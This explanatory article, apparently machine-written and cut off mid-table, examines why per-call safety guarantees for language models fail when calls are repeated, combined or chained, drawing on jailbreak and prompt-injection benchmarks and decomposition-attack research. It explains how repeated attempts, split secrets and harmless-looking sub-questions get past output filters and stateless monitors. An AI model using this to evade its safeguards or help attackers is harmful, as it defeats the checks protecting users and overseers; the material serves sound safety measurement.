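# Safety guarantees for a single AI call, and why they can fail when the AI is called many times

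## What a guarantee about one call says, and what it leaves open

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers mostly judge its safety one answer at a time. They estimate how often an answer is harmful, pass each answer through a filter, or check each proposed action against a list of permitted actions. But a deployed model answers millions of requests, and people and programs store its answers, combine them and feed them into further requests. A safety property can hold for each answer alone and still fail for the answers together. Cryptographers and security engineers knew this about ordinary software long before language models existed, and much of the relevant theory comes from them.

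### Calls, sessions and agents

A call gives a model one input and returns one output or action. The input, or context, contains the request and anything the sender adds to it, such as instructions, documents or earlier messages. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a context window that limits how many tokens one request can involve. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a fixed function from a context to a probability distribution over the next token. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the context and applies the function again, until it draws an end marker or the output reaches its maximum length. Because each token is drawn at random, sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different outputs.

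Nothing in that function changes between calls. A model or a safeguard is stateless if it keeps no record of earlier calls. Most language models are stateless because their parameters stay fixed after training, so the output depends only on the context and the random draws. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot appears to remember because software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, but the stored text still goes back into the model as input, and the company bills for it each time. According to Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a developer can write the model's earlier turns. The history a model receives may therefore be false.

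If a system has memory, it sits in the software around the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the running log of a piece of work the session, and the loop that calls the model and passes its requests to tools the harness. When the log is kept outside the harness, a crashed harness can restart from the last recorded event, and serving more agents only requires starting more stateless harnesses. An agent is a model inside such a loop, with tools that let it read mail, run code or send money. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines a tool invocation broadly, to include looking up a record as well as making a payment. A pipeline is more rigid than an agent because the designer fixes in advance which later call receives each call's output.

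A session can grow much longer than the context window. Harnesses then drop old material or replace it with a summary, and memory files can carry notes from one session to the next. An agent may therefore choose its five-hundredth action when the first hundred are no longer in its context, and a safeguard that reads only the current context won't have them either.

### The common forms of guarantee

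A per-call guarantee is a claim, proved or measured, about the output of a single call taken alone.

The most familiar kind of guarantee is a bound on the probability of failure. Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt, one model and one judge (a classifier, a word list or a human) that labels outputs harmful or harmless, and define p as the probability that the output is harmful. Nobody can compute p exactly, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length, so the usual method is to sample. If n independent samples contain no harmful output, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for estimating proportions, puts p below 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 0.5% after a thousand clean samples and about five in a million after a million. The bound applies only to the exact setting in which it was measured. For one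 example prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable). Errors by the judge also affect the bound. *C-SafeGen* (2026), for example, gives a high-confidence upper limit on the risk of unsafe output under a given generation configuration, but it counts an output as unsafe based on its guardrail classifier's score.

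Filters give a different sort of assurance. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function on strings. The provider chooses a set P of permissible strings. The filter returns a string unchanged if it is in P, and otherwise replaces it with a member of P, such as a refusal. If the filter works as defined, every string the system outputs is in P. Deciding whether a string is in P is itself hard, and even a filter that always decided correctly would be judging one string at a time.

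A third approach keeps the output distribution close to that of a reference model that developers trust. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a small "guide" model trained only on text from the intended domain, such as medical questions. The paper's algorithm, VALID, draws an answer y from the main model and releases it only if the main model's probability for y, given the prompt, does not exceed the guide's probability for y by more than a set factor per token. After T rejected draws, it abstains. For every prompt, including one an attacker has optimized, the system therefore produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y), where N is the length of y, k sets the strictness and G(y) is the guide's probability. The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence G(y).

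This is a much stronger claim than a bound for one prompt. In Emde and colleagues' example, a deployer who receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year needs a probability limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ per request. But their certificate limits each forbidden response separately, so the probabilities add up even within a single call. A thousand forbidden responses, each at the limit, would together have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and Emde and colleagues concede that summing over the whole forbidden set is intractable.

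The usual guarantee for agents is that each action appears on a permitted list. *ToolFence* (2026) illustrates how a conventional list can permit the tool that sends money but let the model choose any recipient. A more detailed list can also restrict the recipient. This improves the check on each payment, but the check still has no information about earlier payments.

### Repeating, collecting and chaining

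Composition means using the results of several calls together, and there are three basic ways to do it.

Someone can repeat the same request and keep whichever result suits them. A failure with probability p per call can then occur on any of the calls. The bound on p still holds for each call, but the relevant probability is now that of at least one failure across all of them.

Someone can also combine the results of different requests. In decomposition, a user splits a task that a model would refuse into requests that are each acceptable alone, then assembles the results outside the system, where no safeguard operates. Again, every per-call guarantee, such as that of an output filter, can hold while the user ends up with something outside P.

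Every agent and pipeline chains calls, feeding the output of one into the context of the next. The per-call guarantee may then no longer apply. A failure rate that developers measured on ordinary user requests may be a poor estimate for the tenth call in a chain, which receives text that nine earlier calls have reshaped. When each output changes the next input, small errors can carry the system far from the test conditions. A bound like VALID's avoids this problem because it holds for every prompt, but it still covers only one output.

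Real systems mix repeated, collected and chained calls. Within a minute or so, a coding agent can retry a failed step, gather results from several searches and then act on them.

### Properties of outputs, of sequences and of sets of runs

Whether a per-call check can work in principle depends on the property it has to protect. Some properties belong to a single output, such as containing a banned word. Others belong to a whole sequence. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model the execution of a program as a sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property, in their sense, forbids some "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and that no later event can undo. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may read from a file and may write to the network, but may not write to the network after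 reading from the file. A proof in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which actions a and b are both on the permitted list but a followed by b is forbidden. A check that receives only b and the list has the same inputs whether or not a came first, so it must either allow the forbidden sequence or refuse b when b is harmless. Spending limits have the same structure. *Agents as Software* (2026) mentions purchases that are each valid but together exceed the user's budget. In all these cases, a monitor with the log of the run has the information it needs to detect a violation.

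Some policies concern the set of all runs a system could produce, so compliance cannot be checked from the log of one run. Clarkson and Schneider call such policies hyperproperties. A limit on mean response time over all runs is one example, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but may not let its offers depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free slots on two occasions, and the assistant offers the early slot when the user's other commitment is an ordinary meeting and the late slot when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable by itself, and the leak can be detected only by comparing the two. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines runs one at a time and never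 raises a false alarm will detect no violation of this kind, because each run on its own complies with the policy.

### A secret in two meaningless halves

A small example from cryptography makes the limit on single-output checks exact. Let the secret be the four-bit string 1011, and suppose it stands for something that a system must not release. Toss a coin four times to get a random string, say 0110. Now take the bitwise sum of the two, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree:

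1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

The two shares are 0110 and 1101. Anyone who has both can add them in the same way to recover the secret, 1011.

Someone with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The first share is four coin tosses, so each of the sixteen possible strings has probability 1/16, whatever the secret. The second share equals a given string s only if the coin tosses were s ⊕ 1011, which also has probability 1/16. The same holds for any other secret in place of 1011. Columbia University's *Lecture Notes on Secret Sharing* (2016) prove this for secrets of any length. If the second share is 1101, it is therefore equally compatible with all sixteen secrets. For example, it came from 1011 if the coin tosses were 0110, from 0000 if they were 1101, and from 1111 if they were 0010.

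A filter on the output that receives one four-bit string at a time amounts to a set of strings that it blocks. If the set has b members, the filter blocks a share of the forbidden secret with probability b/16, and it blocks a share of a harmless secret, or four random bits, with the same probability. Better training data or a larger classifier cannot change this, because the string contains no evidence of which of these it is. A filter that never blocks random bits has b = 0, so it blocks nothing.

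A crude filter that blocks every string beginning with 1 will still always stop one of the two shares of 1011, because their first bits must differ. But it also blocks half of all harmless random strings, and it just as reliably blocks one share of any harmless secret that begins with 1. Some harmful results are therefore impossible to prevent by checking one output at a time, however accurate the check is, unless it also blocks harmless outputs indiscriminately.

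A monitor that keeps a short history can still miss a secret split across more outputs than it stores. A secret can be split into ten shares by choosing nine strings at random and making the tenth the bitwise sum of those nine and the secret. Any nine of the ten shares are uniformly random, so a monitor that stores only the last nine outputs has no information about the secret. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a more flexible scheme in which any k of n pieces rebuild the data while k − 1 pieces reveal "absolutely no information". The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* describes a real use, in which seven people hold pieces of the master key that protects the internet's domain-name system and any five can restore it. Clarkson and Schneider use shares to illustrate a property of sets of runs, namely that a system must never output every share of a secret across all its executions.

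This carries over only partly to language models, because most harmful material does not split into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The textbook chapter contrasts proper shares with the naive method of cutting a 500-bit secret into five 100-bit pieces, each of which reveals a fifth of the secret. Decomposing a harmful task is probably closer to the naive method. A request for one component of a piece of malware often hints at its purpose, so a good check on a single output has some chance of catching it.

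The two shares must also come from the same split, because shares from separate splits do not combine. A stateless model does not retain the random string it produced in an earlier call, so the second call's input must include that string, 0110, either in the user's next request or in a file that an agent wrote. A safeguard that reads the second request along with the second output therefore has access to both strings and could recover the original by adding them.

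## Rare failures over many calls

The simplest way to compose calls is to make a lot of them. Suppose that each call fails with probability p and that the calls are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. One call passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n calls all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence

probability of at least one failure in n calls = 1 − (1 − p)^n

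If each call fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, this probability is about 63% for a million calls. For small p, it passes 50% at about 0.7/p calls and 95% at about 3/p calls. The same formula applies to a controller that can fail at each time step.

The expected number of failures is np, which is exactly one in this example. It is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one failure, which is 63%. There is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives an average of one.

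The formula above holds only if the calls are independent. The union bound applies even if they are dependent, and it limits the probability of at least one failure to at most np, the sum of the separate probabilities. This sum can overestimate the probability because it counts a run with three failures three times. If all the calls share one cause of failure, so that either all fail or none does, the probability of at least one failure is only p. If failures never coincide, it is np. The expected number of failures is np in both cases, since dependence changes how failures cluster but not their average number. A developer who knows only a per-call bound can always use np, though it is uninformative once it reaches one.

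### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. With any higher p, the tests would have turned up a failure more than 95% of the time. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%. In general, n clean tests give an upper limit of about 3/n. (The Clopper–Pearson interval described earlier splits the 5% between its two ends, so its upper limit is a little higher, about 3.7/n.)

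A failure rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures in a million calls. Passing the test without a failure is also compatible with any lower rate, including zero. A model with a true rate of 0.01% would pass the same test 74% of the time and then fail about 100 times in a million calls.

A developer needs about 3N tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of failures in N calls is below one. Suppose the developer instead wants to show, with the same confidence, that a million calls have at most a 5% chance of containing any failure. The failure probability per call must then be below 5 in 100 million, which takes about 60 million tests without a failure, or 60 times the number of calls. Even then, the conclusion holds only if the test requests resemble the ones users will send.

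### Requests that differ

So far we have assumed that every request has the same p. In practice, a model may almost always refuse one harmful request but answer a different one once in fifty tries. If a million users each send one request, the expected number of failures is a million times the average p, however much p varies between requests, but the variation matters a great deal when someone sends the same request repeatedly.

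The usual measure for repeated attempts is the success rate at N attempts, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker succeeds at least once in N tries. Suppose half the requests can never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of tries, so the average success rate per try is 1%. After 1,000 tries at each request, almost all of the second half will have succeeded at least once, so the success rate at 1,000 attempts is about 50%. If every request had a 1% chance of success on each try, the average would be the same, but the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be nearly 100%.

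A smoother model draws each request's p from a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. The distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). The smaller a is, the more requests have a p very close to zero.

Take Beta(1, 99), whose mean is 1%, and pick a request at random. The first try fails with probability 99/100. That failure is slight evidence that the request is one of the harder ones, and in the Beta model each failed try adds one to b. The second try therefore fails with probability 100/101, the third with probability 101/102, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving

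share of requests never broken in N tries = 99/(99 + N)

After 100 tries the unbroken share is 99/199, so the success rate is 50%, compared with 63% if every request had p = 1%. After 1,000 tries the success rate is 91%, compared with nearly 100%. For general a and b, the unbroken share in the Beta model is the product of (b + k)/(a + b + k) for k from 0 to N − 1. When N is large, this is close to a constant times N^(−a), so the share shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of tries is multiplied by ten. With a single fixed p, it shrinks by the same factor with every additional try.

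Success rates under four assumptions about p:

| Tries per request | p = 1% for all | Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | Beta(0.2, 19.8), mean 1% | Beta(0.2, 1.8), mean 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 30% | 57% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 91% | 55% | 73% |

The first three cases have the same value at one try but very different values at a thousand. The last case starts ten times as high as Beta(1, 99) but ends lower. If these two cases were attack methods, a test with one try per request would wrongly suggest that the last one is the greater danger to a model that faces persistent attackers.

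The Beta model pessimistically assumes that every request has a p above zero, so every request eventually succeeds if it is tried enough times. If a fifth of requests were impossible, the success rate would instead level off at 80%. A few hundred tries are too few to distinguish an impossible request from one with a p of one in a million.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the Beta model into a forecasting method, SABER. An evaluator tries each harmful request n times, counts the successes, and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. The variant that usually did best then starts from the success rate measured at n tries and extrapolates:

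predicted unbroken share at N tries = measured unbroken share at n tries × (n/N)^a

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and a is 0.5, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 40% × 0.32, or about 13% unbroken.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge. SABER's predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The simpler method estimates each request's p separately, as its share of successful tries, and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. SABER uses the spread of results across all the requests to infer that many such requests have a small but positive p. In one combination,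 the true success rate was 88.0%, while the simpler method predicted 65.4% and SABER predicted 88.9%. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of six percentage points.

The extrapolation formula is accurate only when n is large compared with b. For Beta(1, 99), extrapolating from the true success rate at 100 tries predicts 95% success at 1,000 tries, but the true figure is 91%. Feng and colleagues give a correction that replaces N with N + b + (a − 1)/2, and n likewise, which yields the right answer here. In their data b was usually below 2, and at such values the correction makes little difference beyond about 20 tries.

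Feng and colleagues also observed a change of ranking like the one in the table. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate at 15 attempts. Their formula implies that risk grows slowly when a is small, because N^(−a) falls more slowly and more attempts are needed to reach a given success rate, although they remark that risk grows quickly in that case. The fitted a and b describe only one combination of requests, attack method, model and judge, and may not carry over to a different set of requests.

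### Measuring very small probabilities

Ordinary evaluations would record p as zero for many harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 random answers per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times higher in the larger sample. It rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples.

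The judge also labels 10,000 answers per request, and its errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would on its own make 63% of requests look broken. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because it implies that the false-alarm rate on that model's answers was at most about one in 50,000, if the rate was the same for every request. The rate could still have been higher on other models' answers.

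Plain sampling is an expensive way to measure such small probabilities. To estimate a p of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%, an evaluator needs about a million samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer x counts not as 1 but as

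(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered model)

and the average over all samples estimates p for the original model. Suppose a harmful answer has probability 1/10,000 under the original model and 1/10 under the altered one. In 500 samples the altered model produces it about 50 times, and each time counts as 1/1,000. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1/10,000, the correct value. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would most likely have found nothing.

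The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model's probabilities into the altered version, and they choose the degree of alteration using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates mostly agreed with plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the method's smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of a commercial model usually lack.

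A p measured this way applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of the 25 wordings. A user who asks again in slightly different words is therefore running a different trial, and the p measured for the original wording may be almost no help in predicting the outcome.

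### Forecasting the worst request

An evaluator who has estimated p for many requests can predict how high the worst p will be among the next n. If a share F of requests has a p at or below some threshold, then n independently drawn requests all stay at or below it with probability F^n, and at least one exceeds it with probability 1 − F^n. This is the formula for repeated failure, applied to requests instead of answers. Angell and colleagues used it to predict the worst p in 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests in the larger group had close variants in the smaller one.

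A deployment may receive thousands of times more requests than the test contained, and some may be far more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst requests are to cause a failure. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They measure p, the probability of failure, for each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score, plotted against that score, becomes a straight line at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of n requests, they then extend the line to the score that only one request in n should exceed.

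−ln p for the worst request in n therefore falls as a power of n. Suppose the top one-in-a-hundred request in a test has p = 0.03%, so that −ln p is about 8, and the top one-in-a-thousand request has p = 1.8%, so that −ln p is about 4. Here −ln p halved when the number of requests grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have −ln p of about 2, which means p is about 14%, and the worst in 100,000 will have p of about 37%, far higher than any request in the test.

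Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the highest p among 90,000 requests from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses must have been large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

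In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which software can compute directly from the model's token probabilities, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a set of requests that each get one answer. If p is a request's chance of getting a harmful answer, the overall chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the requests. This can be high even when every p is low, and a forecast for the worst request alone would not show this.

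The most important assumption is that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past usage or a small beta release, but note that attackers may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues' results make this a serious concern, because rewording that no one designed as an attack changed p by orders of magnitude. The forecast also relies on only ten requests, so a different test sample can change it noticeably, and a type of request missing from the test does not affect it.

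### At least one success and success every time

Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it works on every one of k attempts. With one attempt, this success rate equals the chance of at least one success, but with more attempts it falls while the chance of at least one success rises. With p = 80%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds almost certainly, but all ten succeed only 11% of the time (0.8^10). The chance of at least one success is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs a single harmful answer and can keep trying. The stricter measure describes how dependable an attack is, for example for someone who passes it on to others.

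Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that published attack success rates are inflated because they count an attack as successful after a single harmful verdict. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. In this part of the study, though, they repeated only the judge's verdicts. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer. The drop therefore measures the judge's inconsistency, not the model's. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could shift a result by ten points.

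These findings don't make the success rate at N attempts too strict a standard for a developer. A model withstands all N tries at a request exactly when none of them succeeds, so the rate at which its safeguards hold every time is one minus that success rate.

### What developers report for many attempts

Developers publish many-attempt figures mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The figures appear in system cards, the safety test reports released with new models.

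The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results of 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63% at 100 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to TechFeed, a newer benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had nearly saturated the older one. The newer benchmark measures up to 15 attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for three models on an enlarged version, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column below uses 1 − (1 − p)^N to calculate what the rate would be over N attempts if every attempt had the measured one-attempt rate, p.

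| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Expected with constant p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |

All four measured rates are below the constant-p figure, which would be expected if some cases are much harder to break than others. For Fable 5.1, rounding of the one-attempt rate could also explain the gap. Among other developers' models in the same test, the most resistant had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

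Such numbers depend heavily on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts. The same model's rate was 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks.

The success rate of repeated attacks also depends on the type of task. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%.

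Anthropic's September card also describes tests in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In one coding test, 9.26% of all attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios. If p had been 9.26% in every scenario, each would have had about a four in a billion chance of surviving all 200 attempts. Nine survived, so p must have differed greatly between scenarios.

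A stronger attacker in the same environment succeeded on 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. The share of successful attempts fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios. Cutting p by more than three-quarters barely reduced the number of scenarios an attacker could break with 200 tries. All the successful attacks in the run without probes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which a safety classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

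Anthropic considers this a very permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and because repeated real-world attempts raise the chance of detection. The second reason depends on a safeguard that tracks earlier attempts.

In a browser test, Fable 5.1 was attacked ten times in each of 110 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 29 attacks succeeded, across 10 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, none succeeded. If the attacks were independent, 1,100 failures in a row would put p below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. But successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios, so it is safer to apply the rule to the 110 scenarios. By that count, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario might still succeed in as many as 2.7% of similar scenarios.

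OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.6 are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material that agents process succeeded against the Sol version in 3.77% of attempts. We can infer little from this average alone about how often at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. If the attack always works in some scenarios and never works in the others, the rate is still 3.77% after 100 attempts. If all scenarios are equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent, the rate is 98%.

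## Harmless answers that add up to a harmful result

Decomposition can work without any call failing, unlike an attack that repeats one request until a call fails. The attacker splits the task into acceptable requests and combines the answers, so they could complete it even if the model refused the original request every time.

An output filter checks one answer at a time, but whether a set of answers enables harm depends on the whole set, and on what the user already knows and plans to do. Most pieces of a harmful project also have legitimate uses. Someone building a phishing site needs ordinary web pages, and someone building a missile needs control software that resembles a civilian drone's. A filter that blocks these answers also blocks them for web developers and drone engineers.

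Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that data privacy has a similar history. Organisations used to remove names from datasets before publishing them, but researchers could still identify people whose combination of remaining attributes was unique, even though no single attribute identified them.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues classify adversaries by what they want. A security adversary wants the model to produce an output from a forbidden set, so an attack scores 1 if the output is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and prompt injections both fit this description. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a harmful question, whichever outputs supply it. It starts with some beliefs about the answer, sends k requests and updates its beliefs after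 each reply. Its score measures how far those beliefs have moved towards the harmful answer.

Some jailbreaks look like decomposition attacks. In payload splitting, the attacker breaks up a forbidden phrase so that an input filter doesn't recognise it. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker escalates gradually over a conversation. Both attacks end with the model writing forbidden text, which an output filter might catch.

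### Measuring leaked knowledge

Take a question with one harmful answer. Let p_before be the probability that the adversary gives to that answer before the attack, and p_after the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Suppose there are four possible answers and the adversary has no idea which is right, so p_before is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. It asks three permissible questions, and each reply triples the odds on the right answer.

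| Replies received | Odds | Belief in the right answer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 × ln 2 = 0.35 |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.82 |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.90 × ln 3.6 = 1.15 |

Certainty would give a leakage of ln 4, or 1.39. A safeguard that judged each reply alone, always starting from 25%, would give each of the three a score of 0.35, so all three would pass if the provider's limit were 0.5 per reply. Even added together, the scores come to 1.04, which is less than the true leakage of 1.15.

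The log ratio alone would be a poor measure of risk because it ignores how confident the adversary ends up. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the belief by nine, so both have a log ratio of 2.20, but an adversary who ends at 0.9% has learned almost nothing usable. Multiplying by p_after gives 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second. If a question has several harmful answers, the leakage is the sum over those answers only. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would also count an adversary's growing confidence in a harmless answer.

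A provider would struggle to calculate leakage for real users, because it depends on what each user believed beforehand. The same reply that raises a novice's confidence from 25% to 50% might raise an expert's from 90% to 95%, which is a leakage of 0.05.

In the 2024 experiment, the two adversaries were models with seven or eight billion parameters, which was small even then. They answered multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, so Glukhov and colleagues could measure each adversary's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. A larger model, protected by input and output filters, answered the adversaries' sub-questions. On biology questions, decomposition leaked about twice as much information as PAIR, an automated jailbreak method (0.59 against 0.28 with one adversary, and 0.95 against 0.43 with the other), and it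 triggered the filters less often. On chemistry questions, the advantage was statistically clear for only one adversary. The experiment showed that leakage could be measured, but its questions were a weak test of misuse, because leading models would answer nearly all of them when asked directly.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that randomly withholds answers and bounds the expected leakage over k calls. It withholds answers from honest users too, which makes the model less useful to them.

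### Questions that are hard, refused and answerable

Testing whether decomposition helps an attacker requires tasks that the attacker can't do alone and that the strong model refuses to do when asked directly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that existing tests failed one of these requirements. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, most of the models they tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. WMDP fails the second requirement, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 0.1% of its questions.

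They assume an attacker with two models. One is a weak model that runs on the attacker's own machine without safeguards. The other is a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the pieces, and the weak model combines the answers. For a set of tasks T, the uplift is

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, called the misuse rate, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone.

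Brown and colleagues built their test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones and then filtering the results in three steps. They first kept only questions on which three strong models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) agreed about the answer, which left 4,042 of 4,800. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer. Finally, they kept those that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. The same process also yielded 15 cybersecurity questions.

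The answer key is based on agreement among three models, so a question on which all three made the same mistake would have stayed in. There is some evidence that the key is mostly correct. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability on hard biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions. Random or badly keyed questions would be unlikely to produce such a high correlation.

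### How much the strong model added

Each attack could call the strong model at most twelve times per question, and decomposition used Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model. The table gives misuse rates on the 50 biology questions. The jailbreak column shows the rate for whichever of four methods did best against each model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition, earlier method | Decomposition, improved method |
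|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
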